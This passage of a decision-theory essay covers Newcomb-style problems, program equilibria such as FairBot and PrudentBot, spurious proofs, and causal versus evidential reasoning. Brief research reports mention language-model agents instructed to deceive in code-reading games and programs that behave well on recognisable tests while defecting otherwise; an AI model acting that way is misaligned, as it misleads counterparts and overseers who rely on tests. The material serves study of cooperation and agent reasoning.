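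The comparison leaves out that the player, unlike a gambler who has already staked his money, learns that she has lost before she acts and can still refuse the bomb. A defender of FDT would answer that only a player who won't refuse gets such good odds, since the predictor would foresee a refusal and plant the bomb. MacAskill doesn't find it compelling to judge her by how well she does in possible worlds she is not in. Both sides accept the same probabilities but disagree about whether she should still weigh the possibilities that the note has ruled out.

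For a follower of CDT, the possibility that she is the simulation doesn't settle which box to take. Suppose the predictor showed the simulated player the same note, and that anyone who finds Left empty takes it. If she is sure that she takes Left on reading the note, the original almost never reads it. She is then almost certainly the simulation, and should take Left to keep the original alive. If she is sure that she takes Right, she is equally likely to be either player. Taking Left would save the original $100 if she is the simulation but kill her if she is the original, so she should take Right. CDT therefore supports whichever choice she expects to make. This fits the results of Cooper and colleagues, who prove that under certain conditions CDT can support the policy she would have chosen in advance, but not that it supports only that policy.

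### Agent Simulates Predictor

A player with enough computing power doesn't need a note, because she can run the predictor herself. Gary Drescher proposed a problem of this kind in 2010 under the name "Agent Simulates Predictor". In the discussion under *Example decision theory problem*, a forum post that presents it, he credits Wei Dai and others with earlier versions based on the prisoner's dilemma. The predictor doesn't simulate the player in detail. It knows which decision theory she follows and how much computing power she has. She follows UDT, the updateless relative of FDT, and she can simulate the predictor completely. Her extra power costs her money as follows:

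1. She runs the predictor and learns its forecast.
2. She now gives that forecast a probability of 1, and it stays at 1 whether she supposes that she takes one box or both.
3. Since the contents of the box no longer seem to depend on her choice, taking both is worth $1,000 more, and she does so.
4. The predictor can work out that she will reason like this, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
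5. Her simulation correctly shows an empty box, and she leaves with $1,000.

A player with a slower computer could not complete the first step. If she could still see that the forecast depended on her procedure, she would take one box. The predictor would know this and put in the million, so she would be $999,000 better off than the faster player.

A player who follows UDT chooses a policy without regard to what she observes, which is why she takes one box when the boxes are transparent. But she does take the results of her calculations into account, and here she learns the forecast by calculating it. What she learns is true, but she loses money because learning it changes what she will do, and the predictor can foresee the change. If the predictor went only by her nationality, she could work out its forecast and lose nothing, because it would have made the same forecast however she reasoned.

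The steps in the problem are consistent and the forecast is correct, although some commenters on the post thought the problem was incoherent because the predictor seems both to take the player's choice into account and to ignore it. A powerful player could make the forecast incorrect by computing it and doing the opposite, but she has no reason to, and the predictor only has to be right about players who don't try to prove it wrong.

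The post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* shows that being able to reason about the predictor is not always a disadvantage. It models the player and the predictor as programs that search for proofs. When the player has the stronger axioms, she can prove that the predictor will fill the opaque box exactly when she takes only that box, so she takes only that box and gets the million. When the predictor has the stronger axioms, she can still compute what it does but cannot prove that its reasoning is sound. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. One commenter suggests that two-boxing may be right in that case, since she has no guarantee that the predictor's axioms are consistent.

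One proposed remedy is for the player to commit to one box before she has computed much, so that even a slow predictor can follow her reasoning up to that point. She could practise on smaller problems until she learned when deciding early helps, although she might not learn this in time. If she meets the predictor repeatedly, she could also learn that it fills the box when she takes only that one and she avoids calculations it can't follow. That takes many rounds, so it wouldn't help someone who plays once.

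She could instead ignore the computed forecast, as a player who has inspected her copy can ignore what she found, provided the predictor can tell that she will. But she would have to reason as if she did not know the result of a calculation she has just done, and nobody has a settled account of how to do that. She can avoid this difficulty by not running the predictor, unless she needs its output for something else, such as the code to a safe.

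## How can one program check another's code before it cooperates?

In most of the cases so far, the agent could see only part of the other system, or could see it without being seen. In a program game, inspection is complete and mutual. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. In the token trade, a player could submit this program, which the literature calls CliqueBot:

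```
CliqueBot(other):
    if other's source code = my source code:
        give
    else:
        keep
```

CliqueBot can make the comparison without outside help, because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text.

Two CliqueBots give their tokens away, and each player gets $200. If one player submits any other program, the other player's CliqueBot detects the different code and keeps its token, so the player who switched gets at most $100. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. In the ordinary token trade, the only equilibrium is for both players to keep their tokens. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports that J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s. Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium".

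Reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always keep their tokens are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching programs while the other's always keeps. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any result the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. That minimum is $100 in the token trade, so in one equilibrium, one program always gives and the other gives only 60% of the time, for average payoffs of $120 and $240 respectively.

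CliqueBot cooperates only with a program whose text is identical to its own, which makes its cooperation fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, the program behaves as before, but the two texts no longer match, so neither program cooperates. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the same would happen if another group of programmers wrote a slightly different CliqueBot. A player could add a list of acceptable programs, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

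### Proving that the other program will give

A more flexible program would find out what the other program is going to do. The obvious method is to run it, but if both programs do this, each runs the other running the first, and neither ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues study a program that looks for a proof instead:

```
FairBot(other):
    search for a proof that other(FairBot) = give
    if there is one:
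        give
    else:
        keep
```

If the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never gives its token to a program that keeps its own. It is less clear what two FairBots do when they meet, because both giving and both keeping seem consistent with their code.

The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can express claims about its own proofs if each proof is given a code number. Löb showed that if such a system can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Surprisingly, this means that even a system that proves only true statements can't prove that sentence for any P it can't prove.

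The two programs are FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. A is the statement "FairBot 1 gives", and B is the statement "FairBot 2 gives".

1. FairBot 2's code shows that if A is provable, then B is true.
2. FairBot 1's code shows that if B is provable, then A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. The formal system can prove step 3 by reading the code, and step 3 has the form that Löb's theorem requires. So the system can prove "A and B".
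5. Each FairBot finds its proof, and both give.

Vladimir Slepnev found this result first. It holds even if the two programs have different text, are written in different languages or, within limits, use different formal systems. The programs don't have to search forever, because a version of Löb's theorem covers searches that stop at some large enough proof length.

Two FairBots give to each other because each gives when it finds a proof that the other will give and keeps when it doesn't. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also considers the reverse program, CupodBot, which gives unless it can prove that the other program will keep. Two CupodBots both keep, by the same argument with giving and keeping swapped, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot.

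Duclaux and colleagues also solve the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Exchanging "give" and "keep" throughout the code turns each program into the other. Their proof system treats the two words alike, so the exchange also turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways. FairBot never gives to a program that keeps, so FairBot keeps and CupodBot gives. The proof checker Lean has verified this result and the rest of their theory, in about 159,000 lines of code.

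FairBot gives to a machine that always gives, so it gets $200 when it could have had $300. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which gives only if it can prove both that the other program gives to PrudentBot and that the other program keeps against a machine that always keeps. An unconditional giver fails the second test, so PrudentBot keeps against it, but PrudentBot still gives to FairBot and to other PrudentBots. The second test needs a formal system slightly stronger than Peano arithmetic, because showing that FairBot keeps against the machine that always keeps means showing that FairBot's search for a proof fails, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it will never prove something false.

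Proving that a search fails can be difficult even when the search is short. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that keeps only if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. This program gives to FairBot only because its search for that proof fails. To give in return, FairBot would have to prove, within its own limit on proof length, that the search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists.

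Barasz and colleagues study programs that exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impractically long computations, so they do not conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooper and colleagues add that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do.

### Running the other program without an endless regress

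Simulation can work if each program has a small chance of stopping. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that gives outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move:

```
GroundedFairBot(other):
    with probability ε:
        give
    otherwise:
        do whatever other(GroundedFairBot) does
```

When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs gives outright, and every program above it copies that move, so the two programs always give to each other. If ε is 5%, reaching the program that gives outright takes 19 simulations on average.

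The drawback of stopping is that, 5% of the time, the program gives to a machine that always keeps. That machine averages $110, still much less than the $200 it could have had by giving. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the program copies a move that the opponent made in a simulation.

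A program can use this method without understanding the other program's code, as long as it can run it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a FairBot that uses simulation and one that uses proofs cooperate with each other. But Oesterheld's program shares FairBot's fault of cooperating with a program that always cooperates.

Games with three players are harder because, if each program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts almost two more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared list of random numbers that fixes how many levels of simulation there will be. Their programs can then sustain any result that gives each player more than it could secure against hostile opponents.

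Some of these results can't be achieved without shared random numbers. In one example, three pirates get ten gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate whose program defects with 75% probability can average more than 10.6 pieces however the others respond. The other pirates' simulations reveal the defection only 75% of the time, and they don't detect it on the same occasions, so they can't coordinate the punishment.

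### When an agent reasons about its own code

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots cooperate, but it can make an agent that studies its own code choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of its very simple universe:

```
Universe():
    if Agent() = 10: return 10
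    if Agent() = 5:  return 5

Agent():
    search for a proof that
        "if Agent() = 5 then Universe() = x, and
         if Agent() = 10 then Universe() = y"
        for some x greater than y
    if there is one: return 5
    else: return 10
```

If the agent searches long enough for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it always takes the $5, even though requiring such a proof first looks safe.

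The problem, which Schwarz raised against FDT, is that an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. If the agent can prove that it won't take the $10, it can also prove that taking the $10 would give it nothing, or a million dollars. Let P be the claim "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will find a proof and take the $5.
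2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this from the code.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking longer doesn't help the agent, because the proof is valid and the agent never takes the $10 to see what would happen.

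The usual patch is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before considering any consequences, the agent looks for a proof that it will not perform a given act, and performs that act immediately if it finds one. If the formal system proves only true statements, the agent can never find a proof that it won't take the $10, because it would then take the $10 and make the proved statement false. This also rules out the spurious proof that taking the $10 yields $0. The universe's code makes it easy to prove that taking the $10 yields $10, so the two results together would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, and no such proof exists. The agent therefore takes the $10.

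For this to work with limited searches, the first search must allow longer proofs than the second, so that it would find the combined proof. The patch also relies heavily on the formal system being sound. If an unsound system proved that the agent would not step in front of a train, the rule would make the agent step in front of it.

An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, the expected value of taking it is undefined, because the calculation divides by zero. Giving every act a small probability avoids the division, but the result can still mislead. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that would take the best act only if it had been damaged by cosmic rays. The agent then associates that act with being damaged, and may reject it for that reason.

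### Cooperating on a partial view

Most agents cannot read each other's full code. The players in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* see only a noisy measure of how different they are, and each cooperates when that measure is within a threshold it has chosen. In the earlier example, two thresholds of 1 were an equilibrium, but so is any shared threshold between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 0.4, each player cooperates only 40% of the time. If one player raised its threshold to 0.5, the measured difference would also rise by 0.1, so that player would cooperate no more often and the other would cooperate less.

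With a suitable measure of difference, these games can sustain every cooperative result that full access to the code can, including unequal ones. More natural measures exclude the unequal results. Suppose the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for exact copies and reveals little about very different players. Then, in games like the token trade, the players receive equal payoffs in any equilibrium that they could not jointly improve on by moving to another.

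Learning to cooperate in this way is harder. In the same paper, researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, with each network repeatedly adjusting to the other. In all 26 runs that started from random settings, the networks generally ended up defecting. In 28 other runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and random opponents, and 26 of these runs ended in partial cooperation. The average score was −2.77, where full cooperation scores −1 and full defection −5. The networks had already learned to cooperate with copies in the first stage of training, and they lost some of that cooperation once they trained against each other.

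Duclaux and colleagues ask how much one program must be able to see of the other. In their model, each program receives a set of probabilities for which program it is facing. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the possible results (when nobody randomises) are the same as in the game without code reading. Tests have this weakness if the other program can recognise them, because it can behave well on every test input and defect on a different one.

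The experiments use eight programs, including CupodBot and a FairBot with limited searches. When every program can identify its opponent, all the simulated populations end up fully cooperative. When a signal only partly identifies the opponent, the result depends on how cautious the programs are. A program with caution 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. At that level, full cooperation is impossible when the signal removes 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but at 48% it becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. At caution 0.5, the signal has to remove only 14% if it compares what the programs do, and 7% if it compares their code. Programs that cooperate only when certain need a signal that fully identifies the opponent.

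These figures depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about which short proofs exist. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears when programs can see enough, but it no longer appears at a single threshold.

### Language models as readers of code

Language models can read code without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% when they had scrambled every name in the code. The models did worse on strategies that used randomness.

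In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and revised them nine times after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some copies had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents. The programs examined each other's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the models reacted to earlier rounds instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat.

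This is weak evidence that reading code led the models to cooperate. Each match lasted ten moves, so a program could punish defection on the next move without reading any code. A one-shot game would be a better test. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs, which would also let them respond to code too complex for a proof. Unlike FairBot, a program that relied on such an interpreter would not be guaranteed to avoid exploitation.

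### Is this evidence about one's own choice?

The person who submits a program affects the other program's move by an ordinary causal path, because the other program reads the submitted code. If the other player has submitted FairBot, a program that always keeps the money earns $100, while another FairBot earns $200. A follower of CDT would therefore submit FairBot too. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* takes the submitter's point of view to avoid the philosophical dispute about what the agent itself should do.

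Howard's paper also set out the older argument from superrationality, which treats one's own choice as evidence about the other player's. Two CliqueBots don't need this argument. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that a program equilibrium doesn't ensure that the programs would still have matched if one player had chosen differently. The programs would then have differed, and the other player's program would have punished the change. Identical agents that can't read each other's code can't punish a change this way, so the case for their cooperating still rests on the link between their choices.

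The programs don't treat their own choices as evidence either. FairBot checks only what the other program will do, and gives even to a program that would have given anyway. Another program in the literature comes closer, because it gives if it can prove that "if I give, the other program gives". That condition includes its own choice, but it still gives to a program that always gives, because it never checks what would happen if it kept.

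To use the other program's code as evidence about its own choice, a program would have to prove two claims, one about what happens if it gives and one about what happens if it keeps. It will do only one of these, so one claim has a false premise, as it did for the agent choosing between $5 and $10. PrudentBot avoids this problem by checking how the other program treats a different program, a machine that always keeps. This check can mislead if the other program would respond differently to that machine than to a PrudentBot that keeps.

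## Does the link belong in the model of the world or in the rule of choice?

In a program game, the program a player submits affects the other program's move, so CDT can account for the link without modification. But a clone in the next room doesn't read the agent's code, so a CDT agent reasons that its choice can't affect the clone's and keeps its token. When Soares published his posts on decision theory in 2014, readers disagreed about which part of the agent caused this.

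Soares blamed the way CDT evaluates acts. A commenter called Vaniver defended that rule and blamed the world-model, or "physics module", which supplies the rule's probabilities. If the module treats a perfect copy's move as independent of the agent's, it is wrong. With a correct graph, the same rule would lead the agent to give its token away.

Soares agreed that the two moves are linked but denied that the link is causal. The do operation means imagining that the agent has been replaced by a machine that always gives, while everyone else still reasons about the original agent. A graph that preserves the link must therefore contain lines that most people would not call causal, and Soares thought an agent using such a graph had already gone beyond CDT. By the end of the exchange, he thought he and Vaniver mostly agreed, since both saw drawing the right graph as the hard part.

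Soares also compared the link to a die roll that someone records in two envelopes, one of which then travels to Alpha Centauri. Opening the envelope at home reveals at once what the distant one contains, although no signal passes between them. A two-boxer can accept this, because opening one envelope doesn't change what is in the other. The example shows that a link can provide information without being causal, but the dispute is about whether an agent should also base its choice on such a link.

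### Three graphs of Newcomb's problem

Suppose that half of all players take one box and that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

In the simplest graph, one arrow runs from the choice to the winnings and another from the prediction to the winnings. Nothing connects the choice with the prediction, so they are independent. The box is then full with the same probability p whatever the player does, so the predictor is right about a share p of one-boxers and a share 1 − p of two-boxers. These shares add up to 100%, so the graph contradicts the stipulation that both are 99%. An agent that used this graph anyway would take both boxes under either CDT or EDT.

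A second graph adds the player's inner state at the time of the prediction, with arrows to both the choice and the prediction. Suppose that half the players are in a state that always leads to one-boxing, the other half are in a state that always leads to two-boxing, and the predictor reads the state correctly 99% of the time. This fits the stipulation, since P(full | one box) is 0.99 and P(full | both boxes) is 0.01. But do(one box) removes the arrow from the inner state to the choice, so the choice no longer says anything about the state:

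P(full | do(one box)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

The result for do(both boxes) is the same, so under CDT one box is worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000. The graph included the link until the intervention removed it.

In the remaining graph, an arrow runs from the choice to the prediction, and both have arrows to the winnings. Intervening on the choice leaves these arrows in place, so the probabilities stay at 0.99 and 0.01. Taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so a CDT agent takes one.

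| Graph | Fits 99% accuracy? | EDT's advice | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and prediction independent | No | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Inner state causes both | Yes | One box | Both boxes |
| Choice causes prediction | Yes | One box | One box |

One objection to the last graph is that a choice made today cannot cause a prediction made yesterday. In a related thread about extending CDT, a defender of the graph replied that a perfect predictor is in effect a time traveller, because it can see the world at any time. If the problem stipulates that the prediction will match whatever the player does, then a graph that lets her change her choice without changing the prediction misdescribes the problem. This argument is more convincing for a supernatural predictor than for one that studied the player yesterday and is usually right.

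The last two graphs can produce exactly the same frequencies of choices, predictions and winnings, so records of past games can't distinguish them, but an experiment could. After the prediction, someone tosses a coin and makes the player take whichever option it selects. If an inner state causes both the choice and the prediction, the predictor will be right only half the time, but if the choice causes the prediction, the predictor will still be right 99% of the time.

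Leslie's player came close to running this experiment. He chose as randomly as he could at the last moment, and the predictor was still right every time. In a medical trial, a link that survived random assignment would be strong evidence of causation, because the randomness is supposed to be unrelated to anything else that affects the patient. But the player's randomness came from his own brain, and the predictor had a replica of it, so his record is compatible with both graphs.

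### The psychologist who reads and the psychologist who watches

Vaniver supports the physics module with two cases about Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions. In one, Ekman reads everything the player wrote about decision theory before a certain date and fills the boxes accordingly, and then she chooses. In the other, he predicts which of two buttons she will press by watching her face while she decides, without seeing the buttons or her finger. In both cases, she expects him to be right more often than not, but she doesn't know exactly what he is relying on and can't hide it from him.

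Suppose Ekman is right 80% of the time, whether he watches the player's face or reads something she has written. For an EDT agent with no further information, taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000 in either case. Vaniver thinks the two cases call for different responses. The player's present thoughts can affect her face and so the prediction, but they can't affect what she has already written. A good physics module would include an arrow from her deliberation to the prediction only when Ekman is watching. A CDT agent would then take one box when he watches and both when he reads.

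The two cases show that a predictor's accuracy does not determine the causal graph. But they do little to show that CDT can handle Newcomb's problem without modification. When Ekman watches, the agent's thoughts cause the prediction in the ordinary way, so any version of CDT would take one box. The case of the old writings is much closer to the original problem, and in it Vaniver's agent takes both boxes and averages $201,000.

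The clone is harder to classify. Vaniver says that the agent's present thoughts bear on a clone's move, yet no causal path leads from those thoughts to the clone, just as none leads to the old writings. Vaniver's test for a graph is whether the things it leaves unconnected really are independent. A graph with no connection between the agent and its clone fails this test, but a graph that connects them only through the template from which both were made passes. With that second graph, a CDT agent that intervenes on its own move still keeps its token.

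An agent may not know which graph describes its situation, even when everyone agrees on how to draw the graphs. A commenter under *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* imagines a terrorist who would bring down a plane if he could, but airport security always stops him. He wants to fly somewhere, so he considers binding himself not to attack this flight. This could get him through if the guards detect what he would do on board, but it may not help if they only notice how nervous he gets when they question him.

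### Moving the choice

Vaniver suggests another way to use the template. In this approach, an agent should intervene on a node only if whoever drew the graph assumed that the agent could control it. In the mirror token trade, the template has arrows to both players' moves. Setting it to "give" makes both players give, so an agent that intervenes on the template gives its token away.

Another reader of Soares's post thought his graph was faulty for much the same reason, arguing that the agent's choice should be a function whose outputs are the two players' moves. Someone replied that CDT itself specifies what the agent controls, namely its own act, and treats that act as having no causes. On this view, constructing the graph is part of the theory, so moving the choice higher up changes the theory, even if it looks like a correction to the graph.

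Yudkowsky makes this change explicitly in timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT, which he presents as an extension of causal networks that represents the decision-maker as a computation. According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the graph should contain nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations, including the agent's own. This changes both the world-model, which gains a node for the agent's output, and the decision rule, which now intervenes on that node. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, formulates the theories as algorithms on Bayesian networks and concludes that CDT and EDT both fail systematically on these problems.

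The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box and can do so without abandoning their theory. His models include the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause the agent's act. If the predictor read the player's intention, the intention causes both the prediction and the act, so no causal arrow has to run backwards in time. A player who treats the intention as what she chooses gets the same figures as in the graph where the choice causes the prediction, so she takes one box.

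Participants in the thread on extending CDT disagreed about whether Spohn's view is still CDT. One described it as CDT with the right graph, while another thought intentions in it play much the same role as computations in Yudkowsky's TDT and called it an extension. Timing is a more serious difficulty for Spohn's view. If the predictor examined the player yesterday, an intention she forms today comes too late to have caused the prediction. If her intention was already settled yesterday, it is unclear in what sense she is choosing it now. TDT avoids this problem because a computation has no date, but it then needs an account of what would follow if the computation had a different output.

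For copies, placing the choice in their shared procedure has an advantage over drawing an arrow from one copy's move to the other's. Suppose both clones decide to give, but a fault in one machine turns its "give" into "keep". The other clone will still give, but an arrow from the first clone's move to the second's would wrongly imply that the second keeps too. If the arrows run from the shared procedure to both moves, the graph correctly implies that the clones normally match and that a fault in one doesn't affect the other. An agent that has to predict the effects of faults, as well as choose, therefore does better with the shared procedure.

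A shared procedure also avoids an objection about distance. In the comments on Soares's post, one reader proposed that CDT should treat the copy's move as the same as the agent's. Another asked what happens if the copy is a light-year away, since a causal arrow between simultaneous moves would then represent an influence faster than light. If both moves come from a shared procedure, no influence has to travel between them. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, Soares argues that an agent with two bodies ten light years apart is a single agent, whose actions move both bodies, until the two see different things. He adds that no physical fact makes one body the real one.

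This removes the conflict with physics, but a two-boxer can still deny that she is in two places. Once the two players see rooms of different colours, they are no longer entirely one agent by Soares's own account, so he has to rely instead on his argument that matching on the one decision is enough.

### Is causation judged from the agent's standpoint?

An agent could keep the arrow from choice to prediction if "cause" were defined slightly differently. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, proposes that causal beliefs are, by definition, those that guide a rational agent's probabilities for outcomes given its acts. Under this definition, causation and evidence no longer diverge in Newcomb's problem, though the causation itself is strange.

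Price models this on Lewis's account of chance. Lewis held that an agent that knows a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident in heads, unless it has an unusual source of information about the result, such as a reliable crystal ball. The philosopher Ned Hall suggested removing the exception by saying that the crystal ball shows the chances to be strange. Price wants to treat causation as Hall treats chance.

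Price also argues that Lewis's view of crystal balls conflicts with his two-boxing. Suppose an agent must choose between two bets on a fair coin. Bet A pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and Bet B pays $110 on heads and $10 on tails. A crystal ball shows that the coin will land heads if the agent takes A and tails if it takes B. Nothing the agent does affects the coin, so under CDT it should take B, which pays $10 more however the coin lands. If the agent lets the ball override the chances, as Lewis allows, it expects $100 from A and $10 from B. Lewis could reply that his principle is about what to believe, and that CDT determines how those beliefs bear on the choice. Price thinks letting the ball guide the agent in such cases amounts to following EDT.

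Price expects both sides to complain that this is a verbal trick, because renaming a relation can't make an irrational act rational. But his proposal has consequences for what to do, since it recommends one-boxing in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem and two-boxing in more realistic cases, where he thinks followers of EDT should also two-box. The proposal is less likely to persuade a committed two-boxer. She can accept Price's use of the word "cause" and say that she cares about a different relation, the one that determines what would happen if someone forced her choice after the prediction. Lewis called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked", and redefining causation doesn't give her a reason to base her choice on the new definition.

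### Deleting the impossible outcomes

One reader of Soares's post thought that CDT goes wrong only because people apply it to outcomes that cannot happen. If two clones must make the same move, the agent cannot keep its token while its clone gives. If the predictor is perfect, nobody can leave with $1,001,000. The reader argued that a decision theory shouldn't evaluate these outcomes, just as a chess program doesn't evaluate illegal moves. Once they are excluded, giving pays more than keeping, so even a follower of CDT should give.

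This works only if the match is perfect. If the predictor is right 99.9999% of the time, all four outcomes are possible, so the CDT agent has nothing to delete and takes both boxes instead of the one it would take with a perfect predictor. One error in a million games would therefore reverse the advice, even though the predictor is already far more accurate than EDT requires to recommend taking one box.

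A different problem arises if the agent and its surroundings are deterministic. Only one outcome is then possible, so deleting the others leaves nothing to choose between. The comparison with chess doesn't help, because the rules fix which moves are legal regardless of which one the program will pick. A defender of the proposal could say that an outcome is possible if the agent has not ruled it out. But what the agent has ruled out depends on how long it has been thinking, and an agent that deletes too much could harm itself, like the one whose proofs led it to take $5 instead of $10.

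Another commenter questioned whether two agents running the same deterministic program can choose at all. Four statements about them must be all true or all false: the first agent was programmed to cooperate, the second was programmed to cooperate, the first will cooperate, and both will cooperate. If the first agent can choose to make the third statement true, it seems able to choose the other three too, including the two about the past. The commenter concluded that either the agent can choose facts about the past or its own cooperation is not up to it. The usual reply was that choosing just means comparing the options and acting on the result, which a deterministic program can do.

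The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this into a bet that needs no clone or predictor. The bet appears in the discussion of *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a forum post about cooperating with distant agents. P is the statement that the past state of the world causes the agent to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Bet 2** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

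In a deterministic world, an agent that takes Bet 2 makes $1 and an agent that takes Bet 1 loses $1. But the agent can't affect the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better in each column, so CDT seems to recommend Bet 1. This case has the same structure as the graph in which an inner state causes both choice and prediction, with the past in place of the inner state.

Deleting outcomes gives the better result here if the agent deletes the right ones. It must delete the combinations of bet and past that don't fit together, but keep both bets as options, even though one of them is also impossible. To do this, it already has to know how its act is linked to the rest of the world. A critic of the proposal pointed out that deletion is then just another name for recognising logical connections.

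Philosophers have tried to solve the problem of determinism both in the world-model and in the decision rule. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that some of CDT's apparent difficulties with foreknowledge belong to theories of counterfactuals. This is close to Vaniver's defence, since it places the fault in whatever supplies the probabilities. Elsewhere Gallow argues that if a deterministic agent had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been broken and the initial state of the universe would have been the same. Schwarz explains how this is supposed to work but is not convinced. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco defends CDT against a related dilemma of Elga's by treating the laws of nature as predictors and stressing that an agent's expectations about its own choice can affect what CDT recommends.

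In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment changes the rule instead. He thinks Newcomb's problem supports CDT and Ahmed's examples support EDT, so neither theory can be right as it stands. On his account, an agent should consider, for each option, the possible worlds where it takes that option and everything its decision doesn't causally affect is the same as in the actual world. It should then ask how probable a good outcome is in those worlds.

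### Is a correct probability distribution enough?

Some followers of EDT think the argument about causal arrows is unnecessary. In their view, an agent that confuses correlation with causation has the wrong probabilities. If it has the right probability for every outcome given each act, it can apply EDT and ignore which way the arrows point.

In one version of the smoking lesion problem, half the population has the lesion, and 90% of those who have it smoke, compared with 10% of those who don't. Smoking protects slightly against cancer. Among people with the lesion, 40% of smokers and 50% of non-smokers get cancer. Among people without it, 1% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers do. Across the population, 36.1% of smokers get cancer, compared with 6.8% of non-smokers, because most smokers have the lesion and most non-smokers don't. But if everyone smoked, 20.5% of people would get cancer, and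 if nobody smoked, 26% would. An agent that based its probabilities on the rates among actual smokers and non-smokers would therefore avoid smoking, even though smoking would lower its risk.

A defender of EDT can answer that these are not the agent's own probabilities, because the agent knows things about itself that the survey leaves out. If all EDT agents reach the same conclusion about smoking, then among them smoking can't be a sign of the lesion. An agent that knows it follows EDT should therefore drop the link between smoking and the lesion from its probabilities, but keep the link between smoking and cancer among people with the same lesion status.

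Critics of EDT reply that the agent still has to know which links to break. A human reader can guess from the names "smoking" and "lesion", but a table of unlabelled columns wouldn't contain the answer. With a causal graph, the agent can work out the effects of many different interventions. With probabilities alone, it needs a separate set of probabilities for each intervention. For example, observing that gold costs $120 an ounce supports different conclusions about the market than forcing the price to $120 does.

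Correct probabilities suffice, but knowing this does little to help the agent find them. It has to drop the link between its choice and the lesion but keep the link between its choice and a predictor that models its reasoning, even though the frequencies might be the same in both cases. It can tell the cases apart only if it knows how the lesion and the predictor work. EDT lets the agent use this knowledge, but the agent has to make the distinction entirely in its world-model, as it does under Vaniver's version of CDT.

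### When the two sides act differently

The dispute is only about words when both repairs give the agent the same probabilities for each option. Against a perfect clone, an agent that uses the causal rule with an enlarged graph expects $200 from giving and $100 from keeping. An agent that uses the functional rule expects the same amounts, so both agents give, whether or not the first is still called a causal decision theorist.

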